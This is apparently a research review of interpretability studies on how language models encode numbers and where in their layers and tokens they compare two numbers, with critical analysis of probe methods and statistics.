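Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a representation that includes both a size direction and circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the hidden state for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

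[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this is a helix: the number moves round a circle while also moving steadily along an axis. The circle with period 10 gives the units digit, much like the one that Levy and Geva found. The term a rises with size.

In GPT-J, the first principal component of the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 was close to linear in the number. When the range was extended to 360, this component had a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A size direction found on two-digit numbers may therefore not apply to larger ones.

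To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with a fitted version of the hidden state for the original number. They then measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The real hidden state raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the circles without the linear term by 6.83, and a polynomial with no circles by 3.09. For addition problems, the circles alone produced most of the helix's effect, and the linear term, which is the size direction, added little. For integer division by 5, which depends more on approximate size, the polynomial and the helix each raised the logit by 4.55, and the circles alone raised it by 4.25. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test comparison.

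In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe with a range of periods to decode the numbers from 0 to 999 from their embeddings, before the first layer. Accuracy was almost perfect in most models of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and far above that of a linear regression on the number or its logarithm. OLMo 2 32B was an exception, with no clear wave pattern in its embeddings. It still made errors in fewer than 0.4% of additions and subtractions, so the pattern cannot be necessary for arithmetic.

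They take their result to contradict the claim that models encode numbers linearly, but the two kinds of probe had different tasks. The regression had to produce one quantity that rounded to the right integer, which requires an error of less than 0.5 on a range of 1,000 numbers. The periodic probe computes a score for each of the 1,000 numbers as a weighted sum of the embedding's components, then picks the number with the highest score. Its success is compatible with the embedding having a direction that gives a number's size only roughly.

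### Reading size from a digit code

A three-digit number is a weighted sum of its digits:

n = 100 × hundreds + 10 × tens + units

If each digit is a weighted sum of the hidden state, then so is the whole number, which is the sum of the digits multiplied by 100, 10 and 1. A linear probe can therefore recover a number's size from a model that stores only its digits. The result will be imprecise because the probe multiplies any error in the hundreds digit by 100, so an error of 0.1 shifts the number by 10. This fits the high correlation and low precision that Zhu, Dai and Sui found.

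Size is harder to read with a linear probe when the digits lie on a circle, because a circle returns to its starting point, so no weighted sum of its two coordinates can keep increasing all the way around. The table gives the best estimate of each digit that such a sum can produce, first with the ten digits spaced evenly around a full circle and then with them spread over half of one.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
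|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circle | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Half circle | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

On the full circle, the estimate separates low digits from high ones but puts 0 above 1, 2 and 3, and 9 below 6, 7 and 8. It explains 63% of the variance. On the half circle, the estimates are all in the right order and explain 98%. A linear probe would therefore read size poorly from a hidden state that contained only full circles with period 10. Adding circles with periods 5 and 2, as in the helix, raises the variance explained from 63% to 84%, and the helix's linear term removes the remaining error.

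Real hidden states seem to contain a full circle for each digit in some directions and an ordered curve in others. When Levy and Geva plotted the numbers from 0 to 999 in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B along the two directions of greatest variation, the numbers formed a half circle, with a smaller half circle for 0 to 99 at its edge. The numbers increased steadily from one end of each half circle to the other.

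A fitted probe can also make a curved or uneven arrangement of numbers look straight. In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), principal component analysis, which ignores the numbers' values, showed larger numbers crowded closer together, as on a logarithmic scale, but a method that fitted directions to those values did not. A probe's success at predicting numbers on an even scale is therefore not evidence that the model spaces them evenly.

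A model can also have directions for other properties of a number alongside the one for size. Hu and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Math, the size direction was 88.8 degrees from the direction that separates odd from even numbers. This is close to a right angle, so a reading of one was almost unaffected by the other. The direction that separates primes from composites was only 68.8 degrees from the size direction, perhaps because composite numbers become more common as numbers grow.

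### Numbers as strings

In the text a model learns from, 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from two distances. Numeric distance was 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny constant. String distance was the number of single-character changes needed to turn one number into the other. For example, 100 and 200 are far apart in size but one change apart as strings.

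On average across the models, numeric distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, string distance alone about 21%, and both together about 73%. Writing each number as int(570), the notation for an integer in programming, reduced string distance's share to about 16%. Writing it as str(570), the notation for a string, raised it to about 31%. Both distances still had an effect in each context.

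The same mixture of numeric and string distance appears inside Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe was trained to predict the numeric distance between numbers, using layer 25 activations at the last token of the prompt. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with numeric distance and at 0.39 with string distance. Some correlation with string distance would arise even if the model encoded only size, because numbers close in size often share their first digits. But the probe also predicted repeated bands of similarity between numbers that were far apart in size and shared other digits.

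String similarity also affected the models' decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound with a concentration of, say, 785 parts per million, and asked them to choose the closer of two test tubes, 685 or 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar-looking number in 37% of three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit cases. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%. This task requires comparing two differences, which is harder than naming the larger of two numbers, so these error rates do not apply to simple comparisons.

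### Predictions about comparison errors

If a model compares noisy sizes, it should make most of its errors when the ratio of the two numbers is close to 1. If it compares digits and sometimes misreads one, an error should depend on which digits decide the comparison. If string similarity makes two numbers harder to tell apart, pairs that share more digits should be harder. The pairs (199, 200) and (100, 200) separate these predictions:

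| What causes the errors | 199 and 200 | 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sizes | Very hard | Easy |
| A misread digit | The hundreds digit decides | The hundreds digit decides |
| String similarity | Easier, no shared digits | Harder, two shared digits |

With a helical encoding, the expected errors depend on which part of the helix the model uses. If it used the linear term, errors would depend on numeric distance. If it used the circle with period 100, it could confuse numbers near 0 with numbers near 99, which are neighbours on that circle.

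Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in exactly one digit, such as 121 and 171. The error rate was 6% when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. Pairs that differ in the hundreds are at least 100 apart, and pairs that differ in the units are at most 9 apart, so noise in the encoded sizes should have caused far more errors for the units. This is good evidence that the model doesn't compare numbers by size alone. The test can't show whether the errors come from misread digits or from string similarity, because every pair differs by exactly one character. Neither explains why the error rate was higher for the hundreds than for the tens.

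Pairs in mixed notation give a different result. Yuchi and colleagues found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters remained near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, even after five solved examples. GPT-4.1 also made more errors on close pairs. A noisy encoding of size would produce this pattern. The digits of 5.7 × 10^2 and 580 do not line up by place, so a model cannot compare them one by one without first converting the notation. The same model might therefore rely on digits when both numbers use the same notation and on approximate size when they don't.

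*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reviews studies of how people compare two-digit numbers. Some of these studies found that people process tens and units separately. For example, people take longer to compare 47 and 62 than 42 and 57, although both pairs are 15 apart. In the slower pair, the smaller number has the larger units digit. Similar matched pairs would test whether a language model's errors come from how it encodes individual digits or how it encodes overall size.

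## Where the comparison becomes readable, by layer and token

The hidden state at 570 can encode that number's size perfectly and contain nothing about 580. Finding where a model combines information about the two numbers requires fitting comparison probes at many layers and, ideally, at many tokens. Yuchi and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of seven models, but only at the last token of the prompt. Hindupur and colleagues varied both the layer and the token, but in one model.

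### Seven models, read at the last token

The seven models have open weights and 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, Yuchi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 8,000 training prompts with cross-notation pairs, such as 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. They kept 1,600 others for testing.

The table below gives the test accuracies, with the number of errors and the 95% sampling interval calculated from each. It also shows how many digits of an ordinary number each model's tokenizer puts in one token.

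| Model | Digits per token | Probe accuracy | Errors in 1,600 | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 98.88% | 18 | ±0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 98.44% | 25 | ±0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 97.38% | 42 | ±0.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 96.44% | 57 | ±0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Up to 3 | 95.62% | 70 | ±1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Up to 3 | 94.81% | 83 | ±1.1 |
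| OLMo-2-1124-7B | Up to 3 | 93.50% | 104 | ±1.2 |

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For OLMo-2 this is √(0.935 × 0.065 / 1,600), or 0.62 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The gap of 5.4 points between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance. The gaps of 0.4 points between Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B and 1.3 points between Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 could easily be due to chance. The intervals account only for the random choice of test pairs. All the prompts share one template, so a different wording could move an accuracy outside its interval.

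The four models that split numbers into single digits all scored higher than the three with longer tokens. If tokenization made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 35 times. But the models also differ in training data and many other ways, and two of the three with longer tokens derive from Llama 3.1, so they are hardly independent. Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether tokenization affects the probes.

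The baseline for these accuracies is about 75%, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing, because a probe could reach 75% at a layer where the hidden state at the last token encodes the size of only one number. If a share u of the possible numbers lies below the first number, and the second number is drawn independently from the same range, the first is larger with probability u. The best guess is then right with probability max(u, 1 − u), which averages 0.75 over all values of u from 0 to 1. Probes on all seven models score well above this baseline, so the hidden states at the last token must contain information about both numbers.

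When Yuchi and colleagues broke the results down by number of digits, the probes did not get worse as the numbers grew longer, although the models' stated answers generally did. For this check they used a second version of the dataset, adding up to four random decimal digits to each number before converting one number in each pair. They describe the two versions as interchangeable for their experiments. If the test set contains equally many pairs of each length, there are about 200 per length, and an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 points. The test could therefore miss a small decline with length.

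### Sizes first, the comparison later

Across the seven models, Yuchi and colleagues found that magnitude probes became accurate only after several layers, and comparison probes later still. Both performed poorly in the first three layers. They report that comparison probes consistently exceeded 95% accuracy in the higher layers, but their test accuracies support this for only five of the models. Llama 3.1, at 94.81%, is within sampling error of 95%, but OLMo-2, at 93.50%, is not.

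The magnitude probes read the last token of each number, and the comparison probes read the last token of the prompt. The question mark and the answer marker come after the second number, so attention has to move information from the numbers to the end before a probe there can find it, which takes at least one layer. The comparison could therefore become readable some layers after the magnitudes because the model computes it later, or because the model computes it early, at the second number, and moves the result to the end later.

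A third set of probes provides a fairer comparison. They predict log2(a/b), which measures how many times larger one number is than the other, and they read the same last token as the comparison probes. Since

log2(a/b) = log2(a) − log2(b)

a hidden state that encodes both logarithms linearly also encodes their difference linearly. If the ratio became readable at the last token several layers before the comparison did, the delay could not come from the choice of token. Yuchi and colleagues report that the ratio probes were about as accurate overall as the magnitude probes, but they base the order of arrival on the magnitude probes.

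Even at a single token, which probe becomes accurate first would depend on the threshold chosen for each. A comparison probe has to predict only the sign of the difference, whereas a ratio probe has to predict its size, and no level of error for the ratio probe corresponds to 95% accuracy for the comparison probe.

### A map of one model

Hindupur and colleagues mapped where each number and the comparison are readable in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three ridge probes at each of 224 combinations of layer and token, covering all 28 layers and the eight tokens from the first digit of the first number to the space that ends the prompt. One probe predicts the logarithm of the first number, another the logarithm of the second, and the third which number is larger. They tested the probes on the 400 held-out prompts with two-digit numbers.

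Attention only looks backwards, so the rules of the dataset determine the best accuracy that any comparison probe could reach at each token. For a prompt that ends with "60 and 10 is", followed by a space, the limits are as follows:

| Token | What the hidden state can depend on | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any token before 60 | Neither number | 50% |
| The 6 of 60 | Tens digit of the first number | About 80% |
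| The 0 of 60 | First number | About 80% |
| "and", and the space after it | First number | About 80% |
| The 1 of 10 | First number and tens digit of the second | 100% |
| The 0 of 10 | Both numbers | 100% |
| "is", and the final space | Both numbers | 100% |

Accuracy from the first number alone is limited to about 80%, rather than 75%, because Hindupur and colleagues used only pairs with different tens digits. The second number must therefore be smaller if the first begins with 9 and larger if it begins with 1. A first number in the middle of the range, such as 55, gives almost no information about the answer.

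In general, no token before the end of the second number can carry the comparison, because the second number's size is not yet determined. Here, its tens digit is enough to show which number is larger only because every number has two digits and the tens digits always differ. The probes are given only such pairs, so they can learn to rely on this pattern. The model's prompt doesn't establish that every number has two digits, because the solved example at the start compares 12 with 4. When the model reaches the 1 of 10, the number could therefore still be 1 or 104. A probe could score highly at that token even though the model did not yet have enough information to determine which number was larger.

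Tokens that come before a number provide a check on the probes. The hidden state there cannot depend on the number, so a probe for the number's logarithm should have an R² near zero on new prompts. The first number slightly predicts the second, because their tens digits differ, but this accounts for only a few per cent of the variance. A much higher score would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as test prompts that had leaked into the training data. Hindupur and colleagues use the scores at these tokens as floors for the rest of the map and liken them to control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

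The comparison probe has a baseline of 50% only before the first number, where the hidden states are identical in every prompt. None of the eight tokens on the map is that early. Between the two numbers, the probe can reach 80% using only the size of the first, so accuracy well above 50% there does not show that the model has begun to compare them.

Hindupur and colleagues show probe accuracy by layer and token as heat maps, without a table. They used these maps and patching experiments to choose the last token of each number in the middle layers for closer study. At the second number, some information about which number was larger was already present after layer 13. They fitted a direction there to capture the second number's effect on the answer, but it partly tracked which number was larger instead of the second number's size.

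The MLP blocks in layers 14 and 15 complete the comparison, and after layer 15 a single direction encodes which number is larger as a nearly two-valued signal. The comparison was already partly readable at the second number before layer 14, but that earlier signal did not decide the answer. When only the first number was changed, replacing the entire hidden state at the second number after layer 13 never changed the model's answer in the intended way.

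### Arrival at the last token

The result appears several layers later at the last token of the prompt. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, tested this in six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They used questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and swapped the numbers to change the correct answer between Yes and No. They plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation, rather than fitting a probe, and checked whether the Yes and No prompts formed separate groups.

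In Qwen2.5-7B, the groups were not separate at the input to layer 18, but they were in later layers. A single attention head in layer 18 had the largest effect on the answer, and its output separated the two groups clearly. The other Qwen models showed the same pattern at similar relative depths:

| Model | Layers in total | Layer where the groups separate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 |
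| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 |

Bhardia and colleagues found that the relevant information appeared much earlier in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B than in the Qwen models, and was spread over more components. The depth found in Qwen therefore may not hold for other model families.

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-3B does not encode a prompt's class before the attention heads in layer 24, but their plots do not support so strong a claim. The plots show only the two directions in which the hidden states vary most, out of thousands, and a linear probe can separate the classes along directions where the states vary very little. More importantly, the plots cover only one token, and the model may already have compared the numbers at another.

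The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the model compares the numbers at the second number and later copies the result to the last token. In the experiments of Hindupur and colleagues, the comparison was complete at the second number after layer 15. In those of Bhardia and colleagues, the classes did not separate at the last token until layer 18. Copying would also explain why the signal came from an attention head, since a head can move a result from one token to another without computing it. The delay of three layers is only a rough estimate because the experiments differed. Hindupur and colleagues asked for the larger of two two-digit numbers, while Bhardia and colleagues asked Yes-or-No questions about four-digit numbers, and only the former used the instruction-tuned version of the model. All the Yes-or-No questions used the same "greater than" wording, so the signal at the last token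 could encode the answer Yes or No instead of the comparison.

Hindupur and colleagues avoided the problem of different prompts by using one type of prompt to ask the same model for the largest of three numbers. They found a direction in layer 15 at the second number that encoded whether it was larger than the first. Another direction, at the third number, encoded whether that number was the largest so far. At the last token, the position of the largest number became visible along the two main directions of variation in layer 20, where an attention head collects the earlier results. In this one model, with this type of prompt, the results therefore reached the end of the prompt about five layers after the comparisons.

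*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* offers a possible reason for the delay. Haim and McNamee (2026) describe a general shift in language models from processing the context in earlier layers to predicting the next token in later ones. The model has to predict its answer at the last token of the prompt, so it may not need the result of the comparison there until the later phase. However, Haim and McNamee did not study number comparison, and the shift may happen at different layers for different tasks.

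The same applies to the last-token probes of Yuchi and colleagues. They show by which layer information about the comparison has reached the end of the prompt, but it may have appeared at an earlier layer in another token. In the seven models tested, the comparison might have become readable at the second number a few layers before it did at the last token, or the last token might have received both numbers' sizes and been the first place where they were combined. Fitting the same comparison probe at the last token of the second number would help distinguish these possibilities.

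### First readable, best readable and computed

Even at a single token, the layer where a comparison probe first does well may not be the layer where the model compares the numbers. A probe can subtract one size from the other itself, so it can reach high accuracy at a layer before the model's comparison, as it does at the second number in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the last token, it can reach high accuracy at a layer after the comparison, because the result first has to reach that token. An early layer may also seem to encode the comparison because the accuracy threshold is too low. In both datasets, for example, a probe could exceed a 70% threshold using only the first number.

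Probe accuracy can peak in a later layer than the one where the model finishes the comparison. Later layers can raise accuracy by strengthening the result or by reducing other variation that interferes with the probe. They can also add new information that makes the result harder to read, which lowers accuracy after the peak.

Peaks can also be due to chance. Suppose the probes at two layers are both about 95% accurate on the same 1,600 prompts, and exactly one of them is right on 40 of those prompts. The difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about √40 / 1,600, or 0.4 percentage points, so a lead of 0.3 points would not show that one layer encodes the comparison better. When accuracy levels off over many layers, the peak may therefore move from one test set to the next.

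The layer where a magnitude probe performs best can be a poor guide to which representation the model uses. For numbers in scientific notation, Yuchi and colleagues found that the best probes for size were near the top of the model. They suggest that these representations arrive too late to support the comparison. If so, the model has to compare the numbers using an earlier, less precise encoding of their sizes, or do without that information. A researcher who searched only the layers after the best magnitude probe could therefore miss where the comparison takes place.

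The layer at which the comparison appears readable also depends on which direction a researcher reads. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a small study done in about 15 hours, tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, whose layers run from 0 to 25, on Yes-or-No questions. At each layer, the author projected the hidden state onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for Yes and No, and took the sign as the answer. Accuracy stayed near chance until about layer 23, where it peaked. It had fallen by layer 25, where it was close to chance for decimals.

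Because the unembedding direction is fixed, this method detects the comparison only once the model has turned it into a preference for one of the two answer tokens. A trained probe can use a different direction at each layer, so it might detect the comparison well before layer 23. For the same hidden states, this method can therefore detect the comparison at a later layer than a probe would, even though the model compares the numbers at the same point.

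## Whether the model made the comparison or the probe did

A comparison probe can score well before the model has compared the two numbers, as in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the probe can itself subtract one encoded size from the other. It can do so for almost any pair of directions along which a model might encode the sizes.

### How two sizes make a comparison decodable

Suppose the hidden state at some token, leaving aside everything else it contains, has the form

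h = v1 log a + v2 log b

where a and b are the two numbers and v1 and v2 are fixed vectors. If v1 and v2 are perpendicular, a probe can use the weights

w = v1/‖v1‖² − v2/‖v2‖²

The dot product of w with v1 is 1 and with v2 is −1, so

w·h = log a − log b = log(a/b)

This is positive exactly when a is larger. A probe with these weights and a constant of zero makes no errors.

If v1 and v2 are not perpendicular, each term of that w also picks up some of the other number. The probe still only needs weights that satisfy w·v1 = 1 and w·v2 = −1. Writing c for v1·v2, one solution is

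w = [(‖v2‖² + c) v1 − (‖v1‖² + c) v2] / (‖v1‖²‖v2‖² − c²)

The denominator is zero only when v1 and v2 lie along the same line, so a linear probe can decode the comparison for any other pair of nonzero vectors. The argument also works with any other increasing function in place of the logarithm, as long as it is the same one for both numbers.

For example, if v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8), then w = (1, −2). The base-2 logarithms of 570 and 580 are 9.155 and 9.180, so the hidden state is (14.663, 7.344). The probe computes 14.663 − 2 × 7.344 = −0.025 and correctly predicts that the second number is larger.

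In practice, the probe's estimate of log(a/b) is noisier when the angle between the vectors is smaller. If both vectors have length 1 and the hidden state has random noise with standard deviation s in every direction, the estimate has a standard deviation of s√(2/(1 − c)), where c is the cosine between the vectors. This is 1.4s for perpendicular vectors, 2.2s in the example and 4.5s when the cosine is 0.9.

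When the vectors do lie along the same line, the result depends on whether they point in the same or opposite directions. If v2 = v1, the hidden state contains only v1(log a + log b), which is the same for (570, 580) and (580, 570), so no probe can distinguish the two orders. If v2 = −v1, it contains v1(log a − log b), so the model itself has done the subtraction.

The same algebra lets a probe decode other quantities, including the product of the two numbers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied arithmetic in three language models and found that probes could decode 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases. The directions for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because related concepts are functions of the same digits. The paper concludes that probe accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

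Training a second probe on shuffled labels does not show whether the model or the probe did the subtraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) used this control for probes that predict the difference between two numbers in a sequence. The real probes did well at every layer and the shuffled ones did not, so the hidden states contain information about the difference. But the shuffled probes would fail whether the model had subtracted the numbers or only encoded both.

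A model can also encode sizes without being able to compare them. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct encoded durations and distances on a roughly logarithmic scale, but performed at chance when asked which of two durations or distances was larger. The hidden states that showed this scale came from sentences with one quantity each, so they don't prove that both sizes were available together in the comparison prompts.

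### 570 against 580

For Mistral-7B, the median error of 2.3% in one decoded size, or 0.033 in log2, already exceeds the gap of 0.025 between 570 and 580, and a comparison includes the errors in both sizes. If these are independent and normally distributed, each has a standard deviation of 0.049 and their difference has one of 0.069. The probability of getting the sign right is then

Φ(0.025 / 0.069) ≈ 64%

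where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the same assumptions, two numbers with a log2 ratio of 0.2, about 15% apart, would come out in the right order 99.8% of the time.

Yuchi and colleagues found much lower accuracy when they compared the decoded sizes. Accuracy began to fall once the numbers were within a factor of 2 of each other, and it was at chance when the log2 ratio was below 0.2. Many errors must therefore be much larger than the median. This is consistent with an R² just above 0.998 because the numbers range from two to nine digits, so the root-mean-square error could be as high as 0.34 in log2, ten times the median.

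The larger errors may fall mainly on one notation. Every pair mixes the two notations, so every comparison would then include a badly decoded size. The two results also come from different versions of the dataset, since the 2.3% error is for whole numbers and the accuracy by ratio is for numbers with added decimal digits.

### Three ways to decode the comparison

Yuchi and colleagues compared this method with their log-ratio regression and their binary classifier.

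| Method | Token it reads | What the fit minimises | Accuracy on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two decoded sizes | Last token of each number | Squared error in each log2 size | Falls below a factor of 2, at chance below a log2 ratio of 0.2 |
| Predict the log ratio | Last token of the prompt | Squared error in log2(a/b) | Higher at every ratio, falls more slowly |
| Classify which is larger | Last token of the prompt | Logistic loss | Much higher than the log-ratio method in four models, similar in three |

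In three of the seven models, the classifier did about as well as the sign of the predicted ratio. In the other four, it was much more robust on close pairs. Yuchi and colleagues infer that those four models are presumably "internally performing the actual comparison task requested by our prompt". They reason that if the hidden state held only the sizes or their ratio, the classifier should have had no advantage over the ratio regression.

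The classifier's overall accuracy confirms that it handles close pairs well in some models. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, about 16% of pairs are close, with a log2 ratio below 0.2. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier was wrong on only 1.12% of all test pairs. Even if all these errors were on close pairs, it would still have got 93% of the close pairs right. For OLMo-2, which had the lowest accuracy, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 59%.

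### Could a better estimate of the difference explain the gap?

Comparing two decoded sizes is a poor baseline for the classifier because the two methods read different tokens. By the end of the prompt, the model may have refined its estimates of both sizes or converted both numbers to a common scale. The classifier could then be more accurate than the baseline just by subtracting better estimates.

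The ratio regression and the classifier read the same token, so the choice of token can't explain the gap between them. This makes the gap in the four models better evidence for an internal comparison. But the two are trained on different objectives. An error of 0.3 in the predicted log ratio adds the same amount to the ratio regression's loss whether the numbers differ by a factor of 8 or by 2%. In logistic regression, correctly classified pairs far from the boundary add almost nothing to the loss, so the close pairs largely determine the weights.

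This difference can produce a gap even if the model never compares the numbers. Suppose the hidden state contains each number's leading digits on an evenly spaced scale, with very little error, so that 5.7 and 5.8 are as far apart as 8.7 and 8.8. Suppose it also contains each number's logarithm, with more error. Both numbers in a pair have the same length, so the leading digits are enough to tell which is larger, and the best classifier gives the noisy logarithms no weight.

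The regression has to reproduce logarithmic spacing. If it used only the even scale, its predictions of log2(a/b) would typically be off by about 0.3. The best fit therefore also gives some weight to the logarithms, and their noise reverses the sign of the prediction for some close pairs. The classifier is more accurate on those pairs, even though the hidden state contains only two separate sizes.

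Nor does the classifier's overall accuracy require an internal comparison. Suppose a probe reads a graded estimate of log2(a/b) with normally distributed errors. To match the classifier's accuracy, the estimate would need the following standard deviation, again with numbers spread evenly within each length:

| Model | Classifier accuracy | Standard deviation needed, in log2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88% | 0.03 |
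| Llama-2-7B | 98.44% | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 96.44% | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 93.50% | 0.21 |

For Mistral-7B, if the two decoded sizes had normally distributed errors with a median of 2.3%, the standard deviation would be 0.07 and comparing the sizes would be about 98% accurate, which is higher than the classifier's accuracy. Actual comparisons of decoded sizes did far worse on close pairs, so the errors cannot all have followed this pattern. Still, the calculation shows that a probe that subtracts two good estimates could match the classifier's score. Yuchi and colleagues' inference is plausible, but accuracy by ratio is not enough to establish it.

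Pairs of much closer numbers would be a harder test. The log2 ratio of 123,456 to 123,457 differs from zero by about 0.00001, far less than any of the standard deviations in the table. A probe that subtracts noisy logarithms would be at chance on such pairs. It could do better by subtracting separately encoded digits, but the error in the leading digit would have to be smaller than about 0.00001 for the answer to stay correct. Accuracy well above chance would therefore be strong evidence that the model had compared the numbers. Chance accuracy would be less informative, because the model might compare imprecise sizes and get the answer wrong.

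### Graded and two-valued signals

A graded signal changes in proportion to the difference between the numbers, so it shrinks towards zero as they approach each other. A two-valued signal has one value when the first number is larger and another when the second is larger, so it is the same for 570 and 580 as for 120 and 990.

Neuroscientists have found both in monkeys that compare the frequencies of two vibrations on the skin. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* describes neurons in the secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch. During the second vibration, their firing rate follows

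rate = a1·f1 + a2·f2 + constant

where f1 and f2 are the two frequencies. For much of the response, a1 equals −a2, so the rate depends only on the difference. This is the same as the case v2 = −v1 above, where the subtraction has already happened but the result is still graded.

*Beyond the Status Quo*, a review of research on a brain rhythm called beta, describes a two-valued signal in the same kind of task. After the second vibration, the strength of the rhythm in the monkeys' sensorimotor cortex indicated which frequency was higher, regardless of the size of the difference. When a monkey chose wrongly, the signal matched its choice.

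Those error trials show why accuracy is a poor way to distinguish the two kinds of signal. If a language model compares noisy sizes and stores the result as one of two values, the stored result will often be wrong for close pairs. A probe that reads it will therefore lose accuracy as the ratio approaches 1, just as it would with a graded signal. The probe's scores on its mistakes distinguish the signals better, because most are near zero when the signal is graded but as far from zero as the correct scores when it has two values.

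### The plot that would show the difference

A scatter plot of the probe's score, w·h + b0, against log2(a/b) would show whether the signal is graded or two-valued. Each point is one held-out prompt, and many of the pairs have log ratios between −0.2 and 0.2. A graded signal produces a sloping band through zero, while a two-valued signal produces two flat bands with a jump where the numbers are equal. In the two-valued case, errors are points in the wrong band.

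Some choices could make one pattern look like the other:

- The plot should show w·h + b0 instead of the predicted probability. The logistic function flattens large scores, so a steep graded signal would look like a step.
- It should show individual prompts, because averaging can turn a step into a slope. If 75% of the close pairs are in the correct band, for example, the average score is only half the height of that band.
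- The probe should be trained on pairs that differ by more than a factor of 2 and tested on closer ones. If close pairs are in the training data, the fit may combine many weak features into a step that is not present along any single direction the model uses.

Pairs in the same notation would help check the method. Yuchi and colleagues report that language models compare such pairs with 100% accuracy, although Levy and Geva measured error rates of 3% to 8% for Llama 3 8B on pairs that differ in one digit. If a model answers correctly even for very close pairs, it must distinguish them at some layer. If the plot then showed no two-valued signal at any layer or token, that would suggest the probe was failing to detect it.

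Hindupur and colleagues found both patterns in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two separate sizes in layer 14 and a nearly two-valued direction after layer 15. But the numbers in each pair differed by at least 10, so the closest ratio could be only 99 to 89, a log2 ratio of 0.15. They therefore could not test whether the signal remains two-valued for closer pairs.

A regression can measure the size of the step. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* used one to test whether models treat the change from one-digit to two-digit numbers as a boundary. It first predicted the distance between two numbers' hidden states from the difference in their logarithms, then added a variable for whether the pair crossed the boundary. This variable explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance. The corresponding test for a comparison probe would predict the score from log2(a/b), then add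 a variable for which number is larger. If the signal is graded, that variable should explain little additional variance.

### Testing the hidden state without a comparison probe

A probe's score always depends partly on how the researcher fitted the probe. Reversing the regression to predict the hidden state from the numbers avoids this. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses this reverse regression to show that a good probe score can mean very little.

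In one experiment, data generated from two known variables passed through a small neural network. When the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained. In an untrained network with 1,024 units, the two variables explained only about 20% of the variation in the features, compared with 99% in a network trained to recover the variables with a penalty on large weights.

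Size and order would explain far less of a language model's hidden state, which also encodes the wording of the prompt and much else. The useful measure is how much more variation the order of the numbers explains when added to a regression that already includes their sizes. Kutluozen and colleagues developed their tests for vision models and treat them only as necessary conditions, so a high score would not prove that the model had made the comparison.

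A simpler test needs no fitting. If a hidden state is the sum of one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on b, then the following combination is exactly zero:

h(590, 580) − h(590, 600) − h(570, 580) + h(570, 600)

Each number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its contribution cancels however the model encodes it. Only the pair (590, 580) has a larger first number, so if the state also contains a two-valued comparison, the combination leaves the full difference between the comparison's two values.

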